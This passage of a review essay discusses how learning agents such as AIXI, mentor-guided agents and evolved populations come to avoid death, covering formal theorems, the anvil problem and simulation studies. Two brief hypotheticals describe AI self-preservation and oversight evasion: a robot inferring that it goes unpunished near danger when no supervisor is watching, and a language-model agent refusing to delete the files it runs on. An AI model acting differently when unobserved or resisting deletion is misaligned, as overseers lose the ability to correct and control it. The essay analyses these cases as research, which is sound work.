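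Both theorems about dangerous environments concern the path the agent takes. Its beliefs about actions it never tries can behave quite differently. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent at the top of a cliff, which can either do something harmless or jump and certainly die. Their AIXI never jumps. In their words, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." Because it never jumps, the dangerous environment and its safe twin predict its percepts equally well, so their relative weights never change and it goes on believing that a jump might kill it.

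This fear is useful at the cliff, but it came from the prior. If the prior had made AIXI just as afraid of a harmless staircase, that fear would have lasted too. Ring and Orseau found something similar in their survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 as long as its program is intact and 0 otherwise. They describe an environment that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Unlike most deaths, this one lets the agent come back and learn from it. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it can't find out if the danger later goes away.

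An agent can come to underestimate the risks it takes and continue to overestimate those it avoids. In both cases, its beliefs may be reasonable given what it has seen.

### When the agent already knows the danger

The argument so far concerns agents that must learn which actions are fatal. Martin and colleagues also studied AIμ, an agent that knows its environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action leads to some reward (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such a fatal action whenever it can (Theorem 8).

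The reason is that death has an implicit value of 0, as in Theorem 5. If the best life available to the agent gives a reward of 0.8 at every step, that life has a value of 8 under the earlier discount of 0.9, so the agent prefers it to death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the same life gives −0.2 at every step and has a value of −2, so the agent prefers to die.

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. A chess player who gets 0 for a win and −1 for a loss has the same reasons to win as one who gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. But the subtraction changes only the rewards the agent receives while alive, and leaves the value of death at 0.

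The survival value function is vulnerable to the same problem. A designer who replaces "1 while alive and 0 when dead" with the seemingly equivalent "0 while alive and −1 when dead" can remove the agent's reason to survive. If death means that no more percepts arrive, the agent never receives the −1, so it gets 0 whatever it does. To avoid this, the designer would have to include death in the agent's model as an explicit state with its own negative reward. So even for an agent that knows everything about its environment, whether it tries to survive can depend on whether the designer assigned the 0 to life or to death.

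Theorems 7 and 8 cover only certain death. For death that is merely possible, the two buttons of Wyeth and Hutter, which they call the "perilous" environment, provide a simple test. Pressing the safe button 1 forever is worth 1. Button 2 pays twice as much but half the time kills the agent first, so an agent that keeps pressing it has a chance of only 2<sup>−t</sup> of collecting the reward at step *t*. That reward also has a weight of 2<sup>−t</sup>, which gives

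$$V_2=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}$$

An agent that knows the odds presses button 1. It weighs the risk correctly without needing a special fear of death.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know the odds and thinks it equally likely that button 2 is harmless. Pressing a harmless button 2 forever would be worth 2, so the agent values pressing it at the average of 2 and ⅔, which is 4/3. This is more than 1, so it presses button 2. It would do the same unless it was at least 75% sure that the button was dangerous. If it survives three presses, it will be 89% sure that the button is harmless, even though a dangerous button would kill seven out of eight agents by then. The informed and ignorant agents have the same rewards, plan equally well and differ only in what they know about the risk. The ignorant agent can't learn that the button is deadly by pressing it, because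 it can only learn from the presses it survives.

### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this depends on interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death, which Wyeth and Hutter doubt. They know of no strong argument that this missing probability, the semimeasure loss, tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. Wyeth repeats in the forum post *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified this interpretation. The doubt is understandable, because a program can get stuck in a loop for reasons unrelated to dangers such as cliffs or roads.

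An alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance, so that if AIXI's probabilities add up to 97%, it has no idea what happens in the other 3%. It then has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with one for each way of dividing the missing 3% among the possible futures. For each policy, the agent calculates the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set would give, then chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

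Assuming the worst about a gap in the agent's predictions changes nothing when the possible rewards include 0 and are never negative. The worst outcome is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

With other rewards, the two readings of the gap can lead to different actions. Both buttons in the perilous environment give a reward of at least 1, so the worst way to fill a gap is with a reward of 1 at every step, which is as good as pressing button 1. Wyeth and Hutter note that this gives button 2 a value above ⅔, and it works out to 4/3. An agent that reads the gap as death presses button 1, while one that reads it as ignorance presses button 2. With negative rewards, the worst case is the lowest reward forever, so an agent that reads the gap as ignorance has no reason to seek it out the way AIμ does in Theorem 8.

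Wyeth and Hutter leave the question open. They admit that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst, and they suggest that there may be a better justified way to distribute the missing probability. The choice between the two readings matters little for the 2012 argument. Under either one, a program that predicts no further percepts is ruled out as soon as another percept arrives, which always happens if the agent is still alive.

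## Can an agent learn what is deadly without dying?

Most people know that grabbing a high-voltage cable would kill them, although they have never tried it. They worked this out from smaller shocks, warnings and what happened to others. An artificial agent might do the same. In their 2012 argument, Potapov and colleagues wrote only that a single agent can't predict the dead state "without some specific prior knowledge". Their argument is strong if the agent would need a complete list of dangers, but much weaker if it would need only something small that almost any sensible designer would include.

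### Would AIXI drop an anvil on its own head?

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) drew on earlier arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky to argue that AIXI could not learn to protect its own hardware properly. Some commenters on the post defended AIXI. The standard example is a robot that drops an anvil on the computer it runs on. No machine can run AIXI itself, so the robot would have to run a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

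The worry arises because AIXI's formula places the agent outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating them. Nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player. Similarly, AIXI could learn every detail of the robot's circuits and still treat them as part of its environment. It always assumes that its future actions will come from the AIXI formula applied to its full history, whatever happens to the chips that store that history.

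Xia first suggests giving the robot sensors that scan its own circuits, but Bensinger replies that more data wouldn't change this assumption. Xia then suggests training in which a supervisor lowers the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift an anvil or wanders towards a volcano. Engineers also deliberately damage the robot slightly, for instance with a magnet that slows its right arm, so that it learns how its hardware affects its behaviour. If eight deadly things have all hurt more as the robot approached them, a robot that predicts well should expect the same of the ninth.

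Bensinger has several objections. A robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge of cliffs, so the supervisor can't simply punish it for going near one. The robot also learns what its supervisors consider deadly, and they won't punish it for approaching a danger they overlook. It might even suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff and is worth a few small punishments on the way.

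His best objection is that the robot may notice the supervisor's hand moving towards the button before each punishment. It can then infer that it won't be punished for approaching the cliff when nobody is around. This inference is correct, since the punishments depend on the supervisor. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the robot works this out sooner.

### Watching others die

The deaths of others are better evidence, because the observer survives to learn from them. Suppose the agent watches 20 others cross the road from the earlier example, which is equally likely to be safe or to kill one time in ten. If the road is dangerous, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them dies, and a single death proves that it is dangerous. If all 20 survive, the agent has, without any risk to itself, lowered its belief that the road is dangerous to 11%, the same as after 20 crossings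 of its own.

This works only if the agent expects the road to be as dangerous for it as for the others. Bensinger thinks people make this assumption easily and AIXI can't. He sees himself as one mind among many, so when he sees someone die or suffer brain damage, he can learn about a group that includes him. Suppose an anvil crushes one of two identical AIXI robots. The other robot's percepts continue as before, so it has only observed another event in its environment, with no obvious bearing on itself.

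Another obstacle is technical. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that an environment containing another AIXI is too hard to compute to be among AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI can never have a fully correct model of its twin. But it is not clear that AIXI needs one, since a person can predict that a falling anvil will break a laptop without knowing what software the laptop runs.

One commenter suggested putting several such robots in a room with cameras, mirrors and cables that let each one read the others' percepts. After a while, the simplest explanation of a robot's observations might be that the same kind of machinery produces its own percepts and those of its neighbours. If an anvil then falls on a neighbour and the cable from it starts to carry meaningless data, the robot has a reason to avoid anvils.

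### Which program is shorter?

Much of the disagreement is about simplicity, because AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. The best argument for AIXI starts from a comment under Bensinger's post. Suppose AIXI has seen so much of the world that its best hypothesis is a simulation of physics, plus an instruction to read the signal from one camera. When an anvil lands on the camera in this simulation, the signal goes dead without any added rule about death. A program in which AIXI goes on seeing the room would need an exception for this camera, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. A 20-bit exception would leave the program with about a millionth of the weight of the one without it.

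If the wire that carries the reward breaks too, the simulation predicts a reward of 0 forever. Martin and colleagues proved that a reward-maximiser treats such a state exactly like death. So as long as its rewards are normally positive, AIXI could avoid anvils just by expecting no reward after the wire breaks, without any idea that it is mortal.

Bensinger counts the bits differently, arguing that for any program that reproduces AIXI's past and then stops, a shorter one reproduces the same past and continues. In AIXI's experience, every run of zeros has ended and every punishment has passed. He compares this to a morning when your toaster keeps burning and cutting you in implausible ways. You would still hardly conclude that making another slice of toast will end the universe, and he thinks death would seem about as far-fetched to AIXI.

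Both counts could be right, for agents with different experience. Bensinger's count seems to fit an agent that has found patterns in its percepts but hasn't worked out what produces them, while the commenter's fits an agent that understands its world well enough to model its own camera as part of it. Nobody has proved which program would be shorter for a realistic history, but an agent that has seen a few cameras break is probably closer to the second case.

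Bensinger also goes too far when he says AIXI can't conclude that it will die. In the dialogue, Xia proposes adding halting programs to AIXI's hypotheses, but the hypotheses included programs that stop producing percepts from the start. How much weight those programs get is uncertain.

A blow that scrambles the robot's memory without stopping it is harder to represent. Another commenter pointed out that some of AIXI's programs ignore its actions after a certain moment and hand control to a subroutine, which could represent the damaged robot. So AIXI can consider that it might lose control, though it would still need a reason to take this possibility seriously.

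Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn even a world where the reward copies the last action. In the proof, an adversary chooses those actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them itself. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent does learn any deterministic world.

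According to a commenter who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, he thinks it won't matter in practice, because the agent will see its own body through its camera, much as people see their own hand when they write.

Bensinger's main evidence that a better design is possible is that people don't drop anvils on their heads. But people have a lot of help in avoiding such mistakes. A parent replied in the comments that their kids would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake if nobody had been watching them. Children also inherit some fears, and later hear about thousands of dangers they never encounter.

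An agent that expects whatever breaks similar bodies to break its own doesn't need a list of deadly things in its prior. With enough safe experience, it could probably learn that expectation too. It could then recognize familiar dangers, but not a danger unlike anything it has seen. To learn about such dangers, it would have to try things or ask.

### Why a thorough explorer dies

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent is in serious trouble if it can't live with doubt about what it hasn't tried. One of the three researchers had this kind of doubt as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful every day.

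AIXI can stop exploring while it is still uncertain. In one example, a simplified AIXI has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 forever after, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. At the start, a plan to try the second action once has a value of 0.59, while always choosing the first has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the step will never come. Another attempt then has a value below 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If it is wrong, it keeps receiving 0.5 per step for the rest of its life when it could eventually have received 1.

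Theorists have therefore looked for agents with a stronger guarantee. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν, the following holds with probability 1:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\Bigr)=0$$

Here *h*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the history before step *t*, the second *V* is the value of continuing with π, and *V*\* is the value of the best possible policy from that point on. Values lie between 0 and 1. This standard allows the agent any number of mistakes as long as it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current situation. An agent trapped in a pit with no way out meets the standard, because no policy could do better from there.

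The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, no sequence of actions has a value that approaches 1, the value of getting the highest possible reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Without it, an agent might find such a sequence and have no reason to explore further. With it, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities that have at least some fixed chance of causing it.

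The proof can be illustrated with an agent that passes a frayed cable every day and has touched it five times, with no benefit. A second world could be identical until the sixth touch and then give the highest reward forever. This world is also computable, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there. If the agent never touched the cable again, its experience would be the same in both worlds. But in the second world it would miss the highest reward every day, and the gap between its value and the best possible value would never close. It therefore has to touch the cable a sixth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later touch.

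If each touch of the cable has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 touches and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Unless someone removes the cable, the agent is certain to die eventually.

A weaker form of asymptotic optimality only requires the agent's shortfall to vanish on average over time. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for this form. They also note that the three best-known agents with either form of optimality explore so much that they end up destroyed or incapacitated, even if the true environment contains a heaven.

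They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. They admit that the word would be silly for a chess program, which can't destroy itself and loses nothing by it. The theorem is therefore harmless for an agent kept securely enough from anything that could destroy it. It is a much more serious problem for an agent that acts in the wider world, where almost anything useful can also be dangerous.

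This result is in one way stronger than the 2012 argument, because it holds for any agent with the guarantee, however good its prior beliefs about the cable. Potapov and colleagues wanted to build in knowledge that makes some hypotheses more likely without ruling any out. Such an agent can stay away from the cable, as AIXI might, but it then loses the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's reluctance to explore is reasonable, given the alternative.

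### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. At each step it either does what it currently thinks is best or lets the mentor choose the action. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot about the world or about how the mentor behaves.

They prove that the chance of Mentee deferring to the mentor falls to zero over time. If Mentee kept deferring at some minimum rate, it would gain an infinite amount of information, but its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. It can earn more because it can use what it has learned in ways the mentor never would.

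In an experiment, Mentee moved around a 10 × 10 grid with dispensers that often give a reward of 1 and traps that give a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than all three of the asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

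The test is small, and the mentor knew about every trap in advance. In the real world, a mentor might avoid some dangers only because nobody has met them yet. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but the authors admit that it could still cause a disaster while doing what it thinks is best. And since the second guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor "from the same position", it would still hold if Mentee were already in a trap.

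### When every step has to go right

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, close part of this gap by changing what counts as success. In their model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is then the product of its payoffs:

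$$P(\text{no catastrophe})=\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\dots\times\mu_T$$

If an agent gets a payoff of 0.99 at every step, its payoffs over 100 steps add up to 99 out of a possible 100, which looks excellent. But their product is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, so the agent has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within those 100 steps. To reduce that chance to 1%, it would need a payoff of about 0.9999 at every step.

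At each step the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. It never sees its payoffs, because in reality people find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The aim is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, and for the share of steps on which it asks for help to fall towards zero.

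The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a possible loss at most proportional to the distance between the two. For instance, a doctor who knows what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can usually do the same for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even so, they prove that an agent can't always meet both aims. For any agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often, there are worlds where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and gives each its own correct action, so advice about one section gives no information about the others.

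Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can only guess in the other 9,000 or more sections, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Because the sections are narrow, each mistake has an average chance of only 1 in 40,000 of being fatal (if the constant in the similarity assumption is 1). But the agent's chance of making no fatal mistake is still only about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to make none.

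We can avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's behaviour isn't such a patchwork. For example, a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance follows a rule with only one number to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule belongs to a known family that an ordinary algorithm could learn when no mistake is fatal, an agent that can ask for help can also learn it when mistakes are fatal. For some families, including the driver's, they also have to assume that the situations the agent meets aren't too concentrated in a few places.

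The algorithm keeps a weighted list of rules the mentor might be following and usually acts on one of them. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights, and it also queries whenever it is about to take an action the mentor has never shown it in a similar situation. The weights make mistakes rare, and querying before unfamiliar actions limits the harm from those that remain.

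### Doing well as well as staying alive

An agent can avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore add ordinary rewards in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They start from a problem they call Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm is guaranteed to choose well without help.

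They compare the agent with its mentor more strictly than Cohen and colleagues do. The agent and the mentor start in the same place, and each then faces the consequences of its own choices. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the difference counts against the agent at every later step, whereas under asymptotic optimality the agent would count as a success.

Under this stricter comparison, they prove that the agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor. This holds in worlds with infinitely many situations, where some choices can't be undone and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. They say no earlier work had shown this. The proof splits the shortfall into two parts, one from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and one from acting worse in the situations the agent reaches. An agent that is guaranteed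 to avoid every kind of catastrophe can't drift far from the mentor's path, which limits both parts.

A serious weakness is that the agent must ask so many questions. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions asked over *T* steps grows roughly as *T*<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask a question on about 3% of them when *n* is 1, and on about 53% when *n* is 10. Real situations would take far more than ten numbers to describe. The agent must also be able to tell exactly how similar two situations are, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

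The authors say that their agent starts with no prior knowledge. It knows nothing about its particular world, but it has a measure of similarity and a family of rules that includes the mentor's, both of which Potapov and colleagues would surely call bias. It also isn't really a single agent, since it relies on a mentor who already knows how to stay alive. And it learns how a safe agent behaves, not what is deadly, so it could keep back from cliff edges all its life without knowing what happens to agents that go over them.

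The agent can't learn from its own narrow escapes, because its only feedback comes from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues leave this kind of learning to future work, and give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after severe food poisoning. They also expect the agent would need to ask far fewer questions if it started with recorded examples.

Agents built on language models start with something like that. Before they act, their developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, including accident reports, medical textbooks and warnings about commands that erase a disk. Such an agent is therefore nothing like the unbiased single agent of the 2012 argument. If it refuses to delete the files it runs on, that doesn't show that a lone learner could discover death for itself, because millions of people have already described death to it. Most of what they wrote is about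 human bodies, however, so the agent still has to work out what applies to a program that can be paused, copied and restored. This is Bensinger's question about similarity, and human experience helps less with it here than with cliffs and cables.

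## How do many lives find values that one life cannot?

Two groups of 1,000 agents each live beside the road that kills one traveller in ten. Agents in the first group are born liking to cross it, and agents in the second are born disliking it. Each agent in the first group tries to cross 20 times, while the second group stays at home. About 122 of the first group survive, because 0.9<sup>20</sup> is about 0.12, and all 1,000 of the second group survive. The share of living agents that dislike crossing has risen from half to 89%, although no agent's preference has changed.

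The population has changed only because each fatal crossing removed an agent, along with the preference that led it to cross. The 122 survivors haven't become careful themselves. If they reason like the Bayesian agent that crossed this road earlier, surviving has made them more confident.

The survivors then have children, who inherit their parents' preference, until there are 2,000 agents again. After the second generation has faced the road, about 98.5% of the survivors dislike crossing, and after the third about 99.8%. Even if only one agent in 1,000 disliked crossing at first, agents with that dislike would outnumber the rest after four generations. This is why Potapov and colleagues thought that evolution could optimise the survival value function.

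Selection can also remove a needless fear. A lone AIXI may fear a harmless staircase all its life. In a population, a few agents will lack the fear. If there is food at the top of the stairs, these agents will eat better and leave more children, so the fear will become rarer even though the agents that have it never test it.

### One learner with many lives

One learner can also have many lives, so Potapov and colleagues' claim that "only" the evolution of many agents could do this is too strong. When a program learning to play a video game dies, the game restarts and the program keeps its memory of what happened, so it can record the 0 that a lone agent never does. If it crossed the road 1,000 times and came back after every death, it would die about 100 times and could estimate the risk to within a percentage point or two.

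Resets require something outside the world that restarts the learner and preserves its memory. This is easy to arrange in a simulation but not on a real road, and Plaut and colleagues assumed that nobody would do it for their agent. A learner can carry caution from a simulation into the real world, but it will have learned only about the dangers that the simulation's builders included. A population doesn't need anyone to preserve a memory of its deaths, because the deaths themselves change which agents are left to reproduce.

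### Inherited rewards and learned behaviour

The agents beside the road inherited a preference and acted on it. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world in which agents also learn during their lives. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt it with open code in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The agents live on a 100 × 100 grid, where they eat plants, hide in trees from carnivores, and die when they run out of energy or health.

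Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in the agent's surroundings and outputs a number for how good they are. The agent inherits this network and can't change it. The action network chooses the agent's moves and changes throughout the agent's life. If the evaluation rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it in similar surroundings, and if the evaluation falls, the agent becomes less likely to do so.

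An agent whose evaluation network gives a high number near carnivores will therefore learn to approach them and will probably die before it has many children. So a slow loop of birth and death changes what agents find rewarding, while a fast loop of learning changes what each agent does to get it.

Inherited rewards let an agent learn to avoid something deadly without dying from it. Under the survival value function, crossing a road safely earns as much as a day at home. If the agent instead inherits a penalty for being on a road, even its first safe crossing is penalized, and it can learn from that to stay away. This is possible because earlier agents without the penalty died.

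Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tested this by running 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, ending each trial when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for those that only learned, 837 for those that only evolved, and 864 for agents that wandered at random. Adding evolution to learning therefore increased survival time by only 6%, and evolution alone did worse than random wandering. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, the averages rose to 1,277 steps with both evolution and learning, 1,149 with learning alone, and 1,013 with evolution alone.

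This is only weak evidence that selection finds good values, perhaps partly because 2,000 steps gave selection too little time. The 1991 study doesn't settle the question either, because it reported no statistical tests and too few details for anyone to repeat it exactly.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

If evolution rewards agents for whatever helps them leave descendants, is the best reward simply the number of descendants? Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) introduced a framework for asking this question. They developed it further with Jonathan Sorg, whose dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), gave the question its usual name. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives the fullest account.

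They separate the agent's reward *r*, which it learns from, from its fitness *F*, which is a score for its whole life. The agent never needs to know its fitness. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\bigl[F(h)\bigr]$$

Here *A*(*r*) is a particular kind of learner that uses the reward function *r*, and *h* is the history of its life in an environment *E*. The formula selects the reward function in the set *R* that gives the highest average fitness over the lives the agent might lead and the environments it might be born into.

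The formula contains one search inside another, like the two loops of Ackley and Littman. The outer search is for a reward function that works well across environments. In the inner search, each agent learns a value function, in the textbook sense, for its own environment. The set *R* includes a reward function that rewards only fitness, so the best reward function in *R* does at least as well as that one.

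In their experiments, it did much better. In one, an agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the agent can't see the new worm until it gets there. Fitness is the number of worms the agent eats in 10,000 steps. Agents rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms, while agents that moved at random averaged 60.5. Agents with the best reward function averaged 408.7. That function gave some reward for eating but put far more weight on actions the agent hadn't taken recently in the same place.

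The agents rewarded only for eating performed so badly because of a flaw in how they learned. They assumed that what they could currently see was all that mattered, so they expected food where they had found it before and got stuck. The reward for novelty kept them moving, which made their false belief about the food much less harmful without correcting it.

Another experiment shows how a short life can have a similar effect. An agent lives in a small grid with two boxes and has to open a box and eat the prey inside right away, before it escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded opening a box, even an empty one, more than simply being hungry. Agents with this reward played with the boxes during the first half of their lives, when there was no food. By the time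 food arrived, they knew how to reach and open both boxes. Some other reward functions made the agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a reward for fitness alone would be enough if an agent could learn perfectly and lived long enough in a stable world. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent should care directly about its number of descendants only if it fully understands how the world works. Otherwise, it does better by also valuing things like eating and sex.

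AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it wouldn't get stuck in the corridors for the same reason. But it doesn't understand its world at the start, and it never will if it dies early. So even an ideal learner might survive longer with an inherited dislike of heights than with a constant reward for being alive. A prior that made heights seem dangerous could have the same effect, and selection would favour either one.

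Singh and colleagues chose the fitness score themselves, and no agent in their experiments could die. Testing whether selection by death alone can produce useful rewards requires a world in which agents are born, reproduce and kill one another.

### The evolution of fear

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated such a world. Prey and predators move around a square arena, where prey eat food that appears at random places and predators eat prey. Every agent uses energy to stay alive and to move. An agent dies if its energy runs out, and it may die earlier, especially if it is old or low on energy. Agents with plenty of energy reproduce without a partner. The simulation has no fitness score and no reward for staying alive.

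Each agent inherits four numbers that determine its reward at every step:

$$r=w_{\text{eat}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m+0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}}+0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

*n* is how much the agent has just eaten, and *m* is the force it is using to move, as a fraction of the maximum. The two *s* terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in view to 1 for contact. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative *w*<sub>pred</sub> in prey "fear". For example, a prey with a *w*<sub>pred</sub> of −40 loses 4 points of reward at each step when it sees a predator touching it.

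Children inherit these weights with random mutations, but not behaviour. Each starts life with a randomly initialised neural network and has to learn how to move, eat and escape. A newborn prey may therefore inherit a penalty for seeing predators but not know how to escape them.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version five times, for 10.24 million steps each, starting with weights close to zero. Each run took about 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor and produced roughly 500 generations of prey. Both species came to find eating rewarding. In three runs, most prey developed a negative weight for seeing predators. In the other two, most developed a positive weight, so they found seeing predators rewarding.

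In those two runs, the prey also evolved a strong reward for seeing one another. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have removed the need for each prey to avoid predators. They found some support for this in one of the other runs, where the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage mostly had positive weights for predators and lived in larger groups. The other was more solitary and turned more sharply when it met a predator. The two coexisted for millions of steps before the solitary lineage became the larger one.

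The grouping explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. There were only five runs, and the differences between them could also be partly due to which mutations happened to come first. The penalty also may not closely match what we normally mean by fear. Prey can see only within a 120-degree arc in front of them, so they can escape the penalty by turning their backs on a predator without moving away. The experiment measured avoidance by how unevenly a prey pushed with its two sides, which can't distinguish fleeing from looking away.

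When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch, the prey became more fearful. Their weights for seeing predators became more negative, and their weights for seeing other prey became more positive. Surprisingly, the predators with the largest mouths came to find eating unrewarding on average. Kanagawa and Doya think this may have stopped them from wiping out their food supply. But these predators may also have caught enough prey by accident that it mattered little whether they found eating rewarding.

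The effect of food was less simple. With more food, most prey had positive weights for predators. With less food, fear hardly changed, perhaps because the number of predators fell from about 23 to 18. The results with more food come from only 5 of 13 runs, because Kanagawa and Doya left out runs that ended in extinction. The values they report may therefore differ from those that usually evolve under such conditions.

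### Why the prey learned to like pitfalls

In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, about half of what it needed to reproduce. In all five reported runs, the weight for seeing pitfalls became positive, so the agents did not evolve a fear of them.

Kanagawa and Doya's explanation is that food collected around the pitfalls, so agents that went near them ate more. Many agents died there, but a well-fed one could survive three or four falls. They conclude that active hunting by predators probably played an important part in the evolution of fear.

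That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Unlike predators, the pitfalls didn't move, kill outright or multiply, and they had extra food around them. Any of these differences could explain the lack of fear. A test with fixed pitfalls that always killed, or with food spread evenly, would help separate these explanations.

A fall into a pitfall brought no immediate penalty, because the reward formula has no term for losing energy. An agent could therefore learn to dislike pitfalls only if it inherited a negative weight for them, and selection favoured the opposite. So the agents' ability to survive a fall and learn from it can't explain why they lack an inherited fear of pitfalls.

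The pitfalls also reveal a problem with the 2012 claim that evolution optimises survival. Evolution favours agents that leave more descendants, and staying alive is only one way to do that. If risking its life for food lets an agent have more children, its taste for risk will spread. A designer who cared only about survival would have to choose which agents reproduce, as a dog breeder does, and make sure that having many offspring gave no advantage.

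### Passing on what parents have learned

A population might waste fewer lives if children could inherit what their parents had learned. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) tested this on a grid where agents can rest, gather resources or divide in two. All agents have the same reward function, but a newborn can inherit part of its parent's learned preferences between actions.

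Wu and colleagues compared inheriting learned preferences with inheriting random changes of the same size in the same situations. They allowed 512 inherited changes in each population and ran each version 20 times. With learned preferences, the population filled at least 95% of the grid in all 20 runs, after 2,290 rounds on average. With random changes, it did so in 18 runs, after 7,160 rounds on average, counting each failure as 20,000. When they erased newborns' preferences, only 6 of 20 populations filled the grid, but all 20 did when newborns also learned four times as fast. This suggests that inheritance helped largely by sparing children from relearning everything.

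The learned version didn't always do better. In one setting, where inheritance of new learning stopped after 1,024 changes, the random version filled the grid in 17 of 20 runs and the learned version in none. When Wu and colleagues raised the background death rate from 0.2% to 1% per turn, every population died out under both versions.

Inherited learning is also a poor way to pass on lessons about death, because parents can pass on only what they learned while alive. If the Bayesian agent that survived 20 crossings passed on its belief about the road, its children would be less careful than agents starting from even odds. Other agents' deaths were evidence of the road's danger, but those agents couldn't pass it on because they had no children after their last crossing. Selection doesn't have this problem, because it depends on which agents survive rather than on what they believe.

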